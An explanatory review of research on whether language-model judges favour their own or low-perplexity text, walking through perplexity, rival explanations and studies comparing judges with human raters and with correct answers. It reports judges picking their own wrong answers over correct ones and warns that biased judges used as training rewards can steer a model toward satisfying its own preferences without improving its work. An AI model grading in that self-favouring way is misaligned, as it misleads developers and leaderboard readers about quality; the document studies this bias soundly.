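# Do LLM judges favour low-perplexity or self-generated text?

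## Judges, perplexity and self-preference

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and writes by picking tokens according to those probabilities. Developers also use language models to grade text. The model that grades is the judge, and the model or person that wrote the text is the generator. The judge receives a prompt containing the task, the text and grading instructions, and returns a verdict. Often the same model is both generator and judge, so it grades its own text.

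### How a judge grades

In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give an example in which a user asks a chatbot to list "the blue items". OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo immediately lists blue jeans and blueberries. GPT-4, its stronger successor, first explains that a language model cannot see the user's surroundings, then lists blue things. When the two models judged this pair, each picked its own answer, while human raters preferred GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

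In direct scoring, the judge sees one text and gives it a number. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked judges to rate a single summary of a news article from one to five.

In rubric grading, the judge decides yes or no on each criterion in a list instead of giving an overall verdict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reproduces a prompt in which a user asks whether to go to hospital if unconscious, and the assistant recommends staying at home. The criterion is that the answer tells the user to go to the hospital, so the correct verdict is "not met". Some criteria describe faults, such as being overly verbose, and for those a "no" counts in the answer's favour.

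Pairwise verdicts depend on the order of the two texts. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, 89%. Researchers usually ask once in each order and average the results. Direct scoring avoids the ordering problem but requires the judge to use its scale consistently across texts. Rubric grading avoids both problems, but somebody has to write the criteria.

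Many studies use the judge's probabilities instead of its written verdict. If the judge gives the token "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2, answer A scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Researchers can then detect a preference for one text even when it doesn't change the verdict.

Public rankings of models rest partly on grades from LLM judges. In June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed a score graded by GPT-4 alongside ratings computed from 42,000 votes by human users. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark that used GPT-4-Turbo as its default judge. The benchmark's developers found that it ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher, and Anthropic's Claude models lower, than human preference did. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct yes-or-no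 criteria, so marking each new model by hand would be laborious.

Developers also use rubric verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model learns to produce whatever scores well, and they use a model's criticism of its own drafts to improve those drafts. Besides misleading people who read a leaderboard, a biased judge can affect training. Pombal and colleagues point out that it can push a model towards satisfying its own preferences without improving its work on the task.

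The worry that LLM judges favour their own answers goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to determine whether the bias existed, and they noted that a controlled study is hard because it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

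"Self-preference" has since become the more common name, though the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) still uses the older one and traces it to the psychologist Brown's work on social cognition. Researchers have not settled whether judges really favour their own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reran four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges being unsure which answer was right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used medical questions and found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did.

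Panickssery and colleagues use "self" in a purely empirical sense, to mean that the judge and the generator are the same underlying model. "Prefers" and "favours" are shorthand for the judge rating its own texts above others, which doesn't require a model to have a self or an attitude towards one.

### What perplexity measures

One possible cause of the pattern is that a judge favours text it can easily predict. This can be tested using perplexity, the standard measure of predictability.

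When a language model processes text that somebody else wrote, it assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. The text's perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token.

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$, given everything before it.

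Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 1.386, which average 1.040. The text's perplexity is $e^{1.040}$, or about 2.83. This means the model was roughly as uncertain at each step as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a text in which the model predicted every token with certainty.

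Now suppose a second model assigns the same four tokens probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The text's perplexity under this model is about 5.66, twice as high as under the first. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so calling an answer "low-perplexity" is meaningful only if the model is specified.

Some papers report the average surprise per token, in nats, without taking the exponential that converts it to perplexity. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) used a base version of the open model Mistral-7B to measure surprise in short stories generated by the base version of OLMo-2, another open model. A base model has not yet had the training that turns it into an assistant. The average was 1.915 nats per token, a perplexity of about 6.8.

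They also describe a mistake they made in measuring perplexity. The first tokens of any text are hard to predict because the model has little context, and a short text has few later tokens to bring down the average. One "story" consisting of the single word "Silence" scored 6.2 nats per token, a perplexity of nearly 500 for an ordinary English word. They fixed this by putting the writing prompt before the story and averaging over the story's tokens only. Without this step, differences in perplexity between answers partly reflect differences in length. Wataoka and colleagues also computed perplexity with the prompt in place.

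A worse limitation is that measuring a judge's perplexity requires its token probabilities for text it did not write, which the companies behind closed models often do not provide. Wataoka and colleagues found the strongest self-preference of their eight judges in GPT-4, but had to leave it out of the perplexity analysis. Perplexity is easy to compute with an open model instead, but this measures the open model's familiarity with the text, which is only a stand-in for the judge's.

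### Fluency, familiarity and quality

A text is familiar to a judge if it is predictable to that judge, usually measured by its perplexity under the judge. A text is fluent if human readers find it well formed and easy to read. Its quality is how well it meets the criterion being judged, such as correctness, helpfulness or safety.

Low perplexity and high quality do not always coincide. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is fluent but false. A correct proof in unusual notation is high in quality but probably also high in perplexity. A sentence repeated twenty times is very predictable by the last repetition, but dreadful to read. Earlier work that Nik Khah and Bahreini review also found that human writing does not sit at the most probable end of a model's distribution, and that the quality of generated text falls off when the text is either very likely or very unlikely.

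A judge's own text tends to have low perplexity under that judge, partly because a model writes by drawing tokens that it considers likely. Wataoka and colleagues confirmed this tendency. When a judge compares its own text with somebody else's, its own is therefore likely to have the lower perplexity.

Strong models also tend to write answers that are both fluent and correct. If a strong judge picks its own answer in 70 of 100 pairs, it may be biased, or it may have written the better answer 70 times. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) makes this objection to win rates in general. For example, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to choose ingredients for a story from a fixed list and then to grade their own and one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Kimi K2.6 rated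 its own choices 1.09 points higher than the others', the largest gap of any judge, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's choices among the best.

Post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant, may also make its writing more predictable. The model imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of answers that people or models have ranked. Research that Nik Khah and Bahreini cite finds that human preference data favours familiar text, an effect known as typicality bias. If so, training a model to write what people like also trains it to write text that is predictable to other models as well as to itself. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured stories by the open model Zephyr and found that they became 24.9% less surprising per token after the first stage of post-training, as scored by a base model from a different family.

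A judge from another developer is not neutral either. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much more predictable each story was to a family's fully trained model than to its base model. These differences correlated between the two families at 0.68 on the OLMo-2 stories and 0.80 on the Zephyr stories. Much of what is more predictable to one trained model is a general chatbot style that is also more predictable to other trained models, and another part is specific to the family.

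A judge may also give a high-perplexity text a low grade because it misjudges the text's quality. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that such texts may come from subjects that were rare in the judge's training data and that it does not fully understand. Mistakes of this kind will correlate with perplexity even if the judge has no preference for predictable prose.

### Rival explanations

Go back to the blue items, where GPT-4 chose the answer by GPT-4. Why did it? Researchers have tested three explanations.

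The simplest explanation for self-preference is that the judge's own text really is better, in which case the preference is not a bias. If this is right, the preference should disappear when the two texts are equal in quality, whatever their perplexities. When the texts are equal in perplexity but the judge's own is better, the preference should remain, and a reference verdict (from human raters, a program or a panel of other models) should agree with it.

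Wataoka and colleagues attribute self-preference to familiarity. They argue that the judge favours text with low perplexity, no matter who wrote it, and that its own text happens to have low perplexity. If so, the judge should still prefer its own text when the two texts are equal in quality, as long as its own is more predictable, but not when they are equal in perplexity. When neither text is its own, the judge should favour the more predictable one about as strongly.

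Panickssery and colleagues investigate the self-recognition explanation, in which a judge favours its own text because it can tell it from other text. If this is right, the preference should persist when the texts are equal in quality or in perplexity. It should be stronger for texts that the judge correctly identifies as its own, and a false label of authorship might change it. However, Panickssery and colleagues note that a model can prefer its own text without recognising it, which is what the familiarity explanation proposes.

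The table takes each explanation as if it were the only one at work.

| Explanation | Equal quality, own text more predictable | Equal perplexity, own text better | Equal quality and equal perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's text is better | No preference | Prefers own text | No preference |
| The judge favours familiar text | Prefers own text | No preference | No preference |
| The judge recognises its own text | Prefers own text | Prefers own text | Prefers own text |

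The middle column shows a limit of perplexity matching. A judge that still prefers its own text at equal perplexity may be recognising it, or may have written something better. To separate these explanations, a study has to control for quality as well. Controlling for quality alone can't separate familiarity from recognition, because both predict the same verdict.

Real judges need not fit a single row. Any competent judge responds to quality, so the question is usually whether a preference remains after controlling for quality, and how much of it familiarity explains. Text from a closely related model is a useful test because it is likely to be familiar to the judge but is not the judge's own. Familiarity would therefore raise its score, while self-recognition would do so only if the judge mistook the text for its own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) covers this preference for text from the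 same model family alongside self-preference.

Even the right-hand column is less decisive than it looks. GPT-4 opened its list of blue items with a disclaimer about what a language model can see. A judge whose training favoured such disclaimers may reward them in any answer. It would then be applying a shared standard of what a good answer contains, rather than recognising its own text or favouring low perplexity, and its preference could persist even if the answers were matched on authorship and perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues attribute the verdict in this example to the judge's policy and stylistic preferences, since both answers were good.

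Ordinary judging errors can also look like bias. A lenient judge over-credits all text, including its own, and an unsure judge will sometimes pick its own worse answer by accident. Pombal and colleagues therefore count self-preference as unjust only when a judge over-credits its own text more often than it over-credits text by unrelated models. For example, if a judge wrongly passes 20% of its own failures, that is evidence of bias if it passes only 10% of unrelated models' failures, but not if it passes 20% of those too.

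## Studies that compare model judges with human raters

To tell whether an LLM judge overrates a text, researchers need another rating to compare with the judge's. Human ratings are an obvious choice, because developers mostly use LLM judges as a cheap replacement for human raters. Three studies that first appeared in 2024 made this comparison, and all three concluded that judges rate predictable text more generously than people do. Their figures describe GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and other models that developers have since replaced, but later papers still cite them for the claim that self-preference is really a preference for familiar text.

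### Predictable text by other authors

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) uses SummEval, a collection of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries of each. Experts had rated the summaries from one to five on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. GPT-4 rated the same summaries and had written none of them, since the collection dates from 2021, before GPT-4 existed.

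Stureborg and colleagues grouped the summaries by rating and averaged the perplexity in each group. They did the same for the articles being summarised. These are their averages for coherence, leaving out the lowest rating, which has no GPT-4 figure.

| Coherence rating | Summary perplexity, GPT-4's ratings | Summary perplexity, experts' ratings | Article perplexity, GPT-4's ratings | Article perplexity, experts' ratings |
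|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

The experts also gave higher ratings to slightly more predictable summaries, but the difference in perplexity between the summaries they rated 2 and those they rated 5 is only 0.44, compared with 2.81 for GPT-4.

Strict grading by GPT-4 could explain the low average perplexity of its top-scoring summaries, but not the higher perplexity of its lower-scoring ones. If GPT-4 gave fives only to the very best summaries, and those were also the most predictable, its top group would have a low average perplexity. But it would also give decent, predictable summaries lower scores, which should reduce the average perplexity of the lower groups. GPT-4's lower groups instead have higher perplexity than the experts' do.

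Greater random error in the experts' ratings also seems unlikely to explain why the values in their column vary less. The experts' ratings agreed with one another more closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.659, where 1 is perfect agreement) than GPT-4's repeated ratings did (0.587).

In the article columns, the experts' ratings show no link between a summary's coherence and how predictable the original article was, but GPT-4's ratings fall steadily as the article becomes harder to predict. This is odd, because the article's predictability has little to do with the summary's coherence. The summaries may explain part of it, since a summary that borrows its article's wording will share some of its predictability. Stureborg and colleagues found another sign that the article affects the ratings. When they withheld it from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the correlation between the model's fluency ratings and the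 experts' fell from 0.237 to 0.212, although judging fluency doesn't require the article.

One weakness is that Stureborg and colleagues computed the perplexities with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, rather than with GPT-4 itself. They also tested only OpenAI's models as judges, and they warn that the results may not carry over to others.

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, compared model judges with human raters using a single number, the BiasScore. It is the rank correlation between a text's likelihood and the difference between its judge and human scores. The likelihood is the log probability that a model assigns to the text given the task and the input. The difference is the judge's score minus the human score, after rescaling both to the same mean and range.

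$$\text{BiasScore} = \rho\,(\text{likelihood},\ \text{judge's score} - \text{human score})$$

A positive value means that the judge tends to overrate likely texts and underrate unlikely ones, compared with human raters. A value of zero means that the gap between the judge's scores and human scores is unrelated to likelihood. Ohi and colleagues point out that a value of zero doesn't mean the judge is good, because a judge that scores texts at random would also get zero.

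The study tested GPT-3.5 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 as judges on two tasks. In data-to-text, a system turns database entries into English sentences, and people had rated 2,846 outputs on five criteria. In grammatical error correction, people had rated 4,221 corrected sentences for grammar and fluency.

Ohi and colleagues also tested a remedy. Their baseline prompt gave the judge eight randomly chosen graded examples. They replaced these with the eight training examples on which the judge had been most biased, each with its human score. The table shows the results over all criteria in each task.

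| Task and judge | BiasScore, random examples | BiasScore, biased examples | Correlation with humans, random examples | Correlation with humans, biased examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text, GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Data-to-text, Llama 2 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Grammar correction, GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Grammar correction, Llama 2 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

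The remedy nearly removed Llama 2's bias on data-to-text but reduced bias only modestly in the other cases. Neither overall reduction on grammar correction was statistically significant. The remedy may also work partly by showing the judge how people use the scale. On data-to-text fluency, GPT-3.5's correlation with human scores rose from 0.41 to 0.55 even though its BiasScore rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.29.

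GPT-3.5 looks about twice as biased as Llama 2, but here too its bias was measured with another model's likelihoods, because Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2's for both judges. Compared with human raters, GPT-3.5 therefore favoured text that was likely under Llama 2. Some of what these studies call familiarity may be predictability to language models in general, rather than to the judge in particular.

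Length also confounds the BiasScore. The formula uses the likelihood of the whole text rather than a per-token average, so every added token lowers the likelihood. A judge that scored long sentences lower than people did would get a positive BiasScore even if the predictability of the wording had no effect on its scores.

Ohi and colleagues expected less bias on criteria such as fluency, where likelihood is relevant to the grade, than on criteria such as whether the text covers all the data. The data-to-text results partly matched this expectation. GPT-3.5's BiasScore was 0.26 for fluency and 0.40 for data coverage. But grading form rather than content evidently doesn't prevent the bias. GPT-3.5's BiasScore was 0.36 for text structure, and the highest score in the whole experiment was 0.46, for grammar in the correction task.

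### The judge's own answers

Neither of these studies had judges grade their own text. Ohi and colleagues suggested that likelihood bias might explain self-preference but left the question to future work. Wataoka and colleagues studied the question using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer before learning which model wrote each.

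The dataset has 33,000 conversations, each with two answers and a vote. Wataoka and colleagues chose eight judges whose answers appear in it, so that each could grade pairs that included its own. The judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and six open models. Wataoka and colleagues scored each verdict by the judge's probabilities for "A" and "B", averaged over both orders of the answers.

Wataoka and colleagues take their measure of bias from research on fairness in classifiers. A program that screens job applicants satisfies a standard called Equal Opportunity if it accepts the same share of qualified applicants from every group. Here the groups are the judge's own answers and other models' answers, and an answer is "qualified" if the user voted for it. The two answers in a pair are numbered 0 and 1. $Y$ is the number of the answer the user voted for, $Y'$ the number of the one the judge preferred,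 and $S$ the number of the one the judge wrote.

$$\text{bias} = P(Y'=1 \mid S=1, Y=1) - P(Y'=1 \mid S=0, Y=1)$$

The score is how often the judge agrees with users who preferred its answer, minus how often it agrees with users who preferred the other answer. A score of 1 means the judge always picks its own answer, and a negative score means it agrees more often with users who preferred the other answer. GPT-4's score comes from these counts.

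| | GPT-4 picked its own answer | GPT-4 picked the other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 | 1,960 |
| User preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 | 278 |

GPT-4 agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 users who voted for it (94.5%) and 118 of the 278 who voted against it (42.4%). The difference between these rates, 0.520, was the highest of the eight judges. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, two open models from 2023, had the next highest differences. Three weaker open models, oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, had negative differences, and the remaining two judges were fairly close to zero.

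Despite the gap of 52 percentage points, GPT-4 chose its own answers only slightly more often than users did overall. Users preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs (87.6%), and GPT-4 preferred it in 2,012 (89.9%). On the simpler measure that Zheng and colleagues used, the difference in win rates, GPT-4 favoured itself by just over two percentage points.

The two measures give different results because GPT-4's answers won so often. A judge that never read the answers, but had learned that one kind usually wins, might pick that kind 90% of the time. It would then agree with 90% of the votes for such answers and 10% of the votes against them, so the formula would give it a bias of 0.80. A judge that reads the answers and uses the same rule only when it is unsure will score below 0.80. The rule would work just as well for an unrelated model as for GPT-4, and it doesn't involve favouring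 the judge's own text.

Voting errors also raise the bias score. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 940 of 1,000 pairs, and users vote for the worse answer 7% of the time, whichever model wrote it. They will vote for GPT-4 in about 878 pairs and against it in about 122, and 66 of those 122 votes will be wrong. A judge that always picked the better answer would therefore agree with 99.5% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 46% of the votes against it, and the formula would give it a bias of 0.54.

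An error rate of 7% is plausible. Two raters who each made independent errors on 7% of pairs would agree on 87% of them, while Zheng and colleagues found that human raters agreed a little over 80% of the time.

A score of 0.520 is about what one would expect from a biased judge, a judge with a sensible rule of thumb, or an excellent judge compared with somewhat careless voters, so none of this proves that GPT-4 was impartial. Having an unrelated model judge the same 2,238 pairs could distinguish these explanations. If that model also scored about 0.5, GPT-4's score would not be evidence that it treats its own text differently.

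The same arithmetic may account for the negative scores, because a model whose answers usually lose will appear to be biased against them. A judge too weak to tell good answers from bad will tend to score near zero, since choosing at random gives 0.5 − 0.5. The ranking of the eight judges may therefore reflect how well they wrote and judged as much as how they treated their own answers.

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to Wataoka and colleagues' work, which is that comparing a judge's scores with human scores does not account for a judge that is generally more lenient than people. This objection applies more to direct scoring than to pairwise comparison, where leniency towards both answers cancels out. But their own method also handles differences in quality more directly, by fitting a regression in which a judge's score for a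 text depends on several factors.

$$\text{judge's score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j \cdot \text{human score} + \gamma_j \cdot \text{own} + \lambda \cdot \text{family} + \eta_d + \text{error}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant, $\delta_j$ is how lenient judge $j$ is in general, $\beta_j$ is how closely it follows human scores, and $\eta_d$ adjusts for the criterion. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma_j$ is the bonus the judge gives its own text. "Family" is 1 if a related model wrote the text and 0 otherwise. If $\beta_j$ is 0.8, $\gamma_j$ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero, the judge gives a text that people score at 0.5 a score of 0.65 if it wrote the text itself and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

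Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected 5,364 answers from nine models to 596 prompts and had three trained annotators rate each answer on up to six criteria. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the strongest models in the set, gave their own answers a bonus. Two older Claude models showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly on faithfulness to the source. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured text from their own families. The bonuses were about 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lie between 0.90 and 1.0. A bonus that small could still decide whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks higher, because their scores were only about 0.02 apart.

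This is better evidence of self-preference than the 0.520, because the number of contests a judge's answers win doesn't in itself raise or lower the regression's estimate. The estimate still depends on the human scores being accurate. If they miss part of a real difference in quality, the regression counts that part as favouritism, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge. Their annotators' Krippendorff's alpha averaged just 0.28, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time; alpha can be low despite such agreement when nearly every score is high. However, the results were similar when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from other models and when they controlled for length.

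The regression also doesn't show what causes a bonus. It assumes that judges and people would score text the same way if authorship had no effect. If a judge scores predictable text higher than people do, and its own text is predictable to it, $\gamma_j$ will include the resulting extra points along with any from other causes.

### Perplexity and the verdicts

Wataoka and colleagues looked for a cause of self-preference. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in the answers' perplexity under the judge, then compared how often the judge and users picked answer A in each group. The two rates should match across groups if the judge and users favour low perplexity equally, and the judge's rate should change more steeply if it favours low perplexity more than users do.

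For four of the six open judges (Vicuna-13b, Vicuna-7b, Koala-13b and oasst-pythia-12b), preference for an answer rose more steeply as its perplexity fell than it did for human raters. StableLM showed no clear tendency to favour low-perplexity answers. Every judge also had lower average perplexity on its own answers than on other models' answers. Together, these findings seem to imply that judges favour their own answers because the text is familiar to them. Wataoka and colleagues also compared each judge's own answers with other answers at similar perplexity differences, and concluded that perplexity is the essence of the bias.

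This analysis leaves out both of OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, the judge with the biggest bias, so Wataoka and colleagues tested models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. These also responded to perplexity more strongly than users did. But the dataset has no human votes on answers by the Llama models tested, so these models could grade only other models' answers, and their self-preference couldn't be measured with the same formula. Only two judges, Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, both showed a marked self-preference and responded to perplexity more strongly than users did.

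Oasst-pythia-12b favoured predictable answers more than people did, and its own answers were more predictable to it than other models' answers. If the familiarity explanation is right, it should overrate itself, but its self-preference score was negative. The score may be misleading because of how often the model's answers lost, as above, but then GPT-4's high score is open to the same doubt.

A judge can also have a steeper curve than human raters without having a stronger preference for predictable text. Users who vote carelessly pull the human curve towards 50% in every bin, so a more consistent judge's curve looks steep by comparison. The experts in SummEval agreed well with one another, but Chatbot Arena's voters were anonymous members of the public, and each question normally got a single vote.

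Later work suggests that perplexity has a modest influence on a judge's verdicts. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared judges' preferences between two answers with the difference in the answers' log perplexity, and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4, which account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. The judges also favoured English answers over Chinese ones even when the difference in perplexity was the same.

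Nik Khah and Bahreini found even less preference for predictable text. They had models from the OLMo-2 and Zephyr lines, at several stages of training, pick the better of two short stories. The untrained OLMo-2 model favoured the more predictable story by about 2.5 percentage points on an average pair, and this was the only preference they could distinguish from zero. The Zephyr models' estimates were slightly in the opposite direction. These were small open models judging fiction, with no human ratings for comparison, so the result doesn't contradict what Stureborg and colleagues found for GPT-4 and news summaries. It does show that not every language model prefers predictable text.

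### Human taste as a yardstick

All of these comparisons treat human raters as the standard, but human raters are also biased towards familiar text, which is called typicality bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

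Zhang and colleagues modelled a rating as the answer's true usefulness plus a weight $\alpha$ times its log-likelihood under a base model. If people don't care about predictability, $\alpha$ should be zero. It was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. They attribute this to familiar psychological effects, such as the tendency to believe and to like what is easy to process. But equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, conventionally organised answer may be both more predictable and more helpful, in which case the raters were right to prefer it.

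Human raters already prefer predictable text, and the three studies from 2024 measured how much stronger that preference is in model judges. They would find no bias in a judge that matched human taste perfectly, even if both the judge and the raters overrated smooth prose. Such a shared preference is quite likely, since post-training draws on human preferences.

Model judges and people may both reward features other than predictability. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reanalysed the verdicts that Zheng and colleagues had collected from GPT-4 and 58 expert annotators on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. Longer answers won more often with both. GPT-4 matched the experts closely on most models, but it seemed to prefer its own answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) raises the possibility that confident or complex wording leads annotators to believe that an answer is true. If model judges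 make the same mistake, comparing them with human ratings won't reveal it.

Comparing a model judge with human raters can also count a difference of opinion as an error. Where GPT-4 chose its own answer and the user chose the other, Wataoka and colleagues often found a difference of style rather than a clear factual mistake. Arena voters report personal preferences, so these disagreements are a good reason not to use GPT-4 as a stand-in for them, but they aren't enough to show that GPT-4 was wrong about which answer was better.

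A model judge's score may sometimes be more reasonable than the human one. Ohi and colleagues illustrate likelihood bias with a database entry recording that MotorSport Vision, an organisation, is in the village of Fawkham. A system turned this into "The Motor sport of Vision is in Fawkham", which ranked 541st of 568 sentences for likelihood. People gave it 85 out of 100, and Ohi and colleagues suppose that the raters took off marks for the stray space in "Motor sport". Llama 2 gave it 2.46 out of 5, then 4.32 after Ohi and colleagues applied their remedy for the bias. They count the change as a success because the new score is closer to the human one. But the sentence turns the organisation's name into an unnatural phrase, and 2.46 doesn't seem unfair.

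## Studies that check verdicts against correct answers or reference judges

A program can check the answers to some tasks, such as maths problems with known results, multiple-choice questions, and code that can be run against tests. On these tasks researchers don't need human raters, and taste matters much less. If the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right, the judge should pick the other one.

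Checking verdicts against correct answers makes it possible to separate deserved from undeserved self-preference. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions, and only one of the two answers to each question is right. The judge's own answer is right on 80 questions, and the judge picks it on 76 of them. On the other 20, the judge's own answer is wrong, but the judge still picks it 10 times. The judge has chosen its own answer 86 times, and 76 of those choices (88%) were justified. The other 10 are harmful self-preference, which means favouring one's own answer when it is worse.

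Studies usually report harmful self-preference as a share of the cases where the judge should not pick its own answer, here 10 out of 20. The judge is therefore wrong in half of those cases, even though it is right in nearly nine out of ten of the cases where it does pick its own answer.

### Mathematics, facts and code

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, applied this idea to eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 lines, all released in 2024. The tasks were 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual subjects, and programming tasks with automatic tests. Every judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Using the same opponents matters because a judge that faced only weak ones would correctly pick its own answers more often.

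Each judge saw each pair in both orders and replied with a single token for "A", "B" or a tie. If it picked different answers in the two orders, the researchers recorded a tie. The table gives results for four of the judges. "Justified" is the share of self-preferring verdicts that were correct, among pairs with exactly one right answer.

| Judge | Maths: picked own answer | Maths: justified | Maths: harmful rate | Facts: picked own answer | Facts: justified | Facts: harmful rate |
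|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.9% | 51.8% | 32.7% | 5.0% | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.5% | 93.5% | 56.9% | 29.1% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.3% | 96.6% | 34.3% | 57.5% | 88.8% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% | 52.5% | 84.1% | 73.5% |

Stronger models picked their own answers more often, and these choices were mostly justified. They were also better judges in general. Across the eleven models, the correlation between accuracy at answering the questions and accuracy at judging answers to them was 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for facts and 0.90 for code.

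The justified share depends as much on the opponent as on the judge, though. On factual questions, 92.7% of Qwen2.5-72B's self-preferring verdicts were correct when the opponent was Llama-3.2-1B, but only 45.0% were correct when it was GPT-4o. Even a judge that always picked its own answer would have a high justified share if its opponents were weak enough.

The harmful rates are more worrying. When Qwen2.5-72B's answer to a maths problem was wrong and its opponent's was right, it still picked its own 86.2% of the time on average. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models make fewer mistakes but favour their own answers more when they are wrong. The results on factual questions support this fairly well. In maths the pattern comes largely from the Qwen models, and in code the correlation is weak. The four Llama models have maths rates between 29% and 40% despite large differences in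 ability.

The 86.2% also probably rests on few cases. It is an unweighted average over seven opponents, and Qwen2.5-72B's rate was exactly 100% against five of them and 50% against a sixth. Such round figures suggest only a handful of problems each, which is plausible because a strong model seldom fails a problem that a weak one solves. GPT-4o, the strongest opponent, probably supplied more such cases, and the rate against it was 53.3% in maths and 20.7% on facts.

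Even a reliable harmful rate wouldn't show that judges favour answers because they wrote them. A model that solves a problem wrongly will often make the same mistake when grading it, and would then accept the wrong answer whichever model wrote it. To rule this out, researchers need to know how often the judge accepts other models' wrong answers, but the judges in this study only graded pairs that included one of their own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, which reran this study's design along with others, attributes most of the effect to judges being unsure of the answer.

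A judge that answers with a single token also has no room to check anyone's working, so Chen and colleagues tried two alternatives. In the first, the same model reasoned step by step before giving its verdict. In the second, the judges were Llama and Qwen models of matching size that DeepSeek had trained to produce long chains of reasoning. These are the harmful rates in maths.

| Judge | Single token | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning model of the same size |
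|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |

The drop is large, but smaller on factual questions, where Llama-3.1-8B went from 48.1% to 41.2% with step-by-step reasoning. This fits the idea that many harmful verdicts are ordinary mistakes, since reasoning can uncover an arithmetic error but helps less when the model has a fact wrong. The last column is harder to interpret because a reasoning model also writes its own answers, so both the judge and the text it grades have changed.

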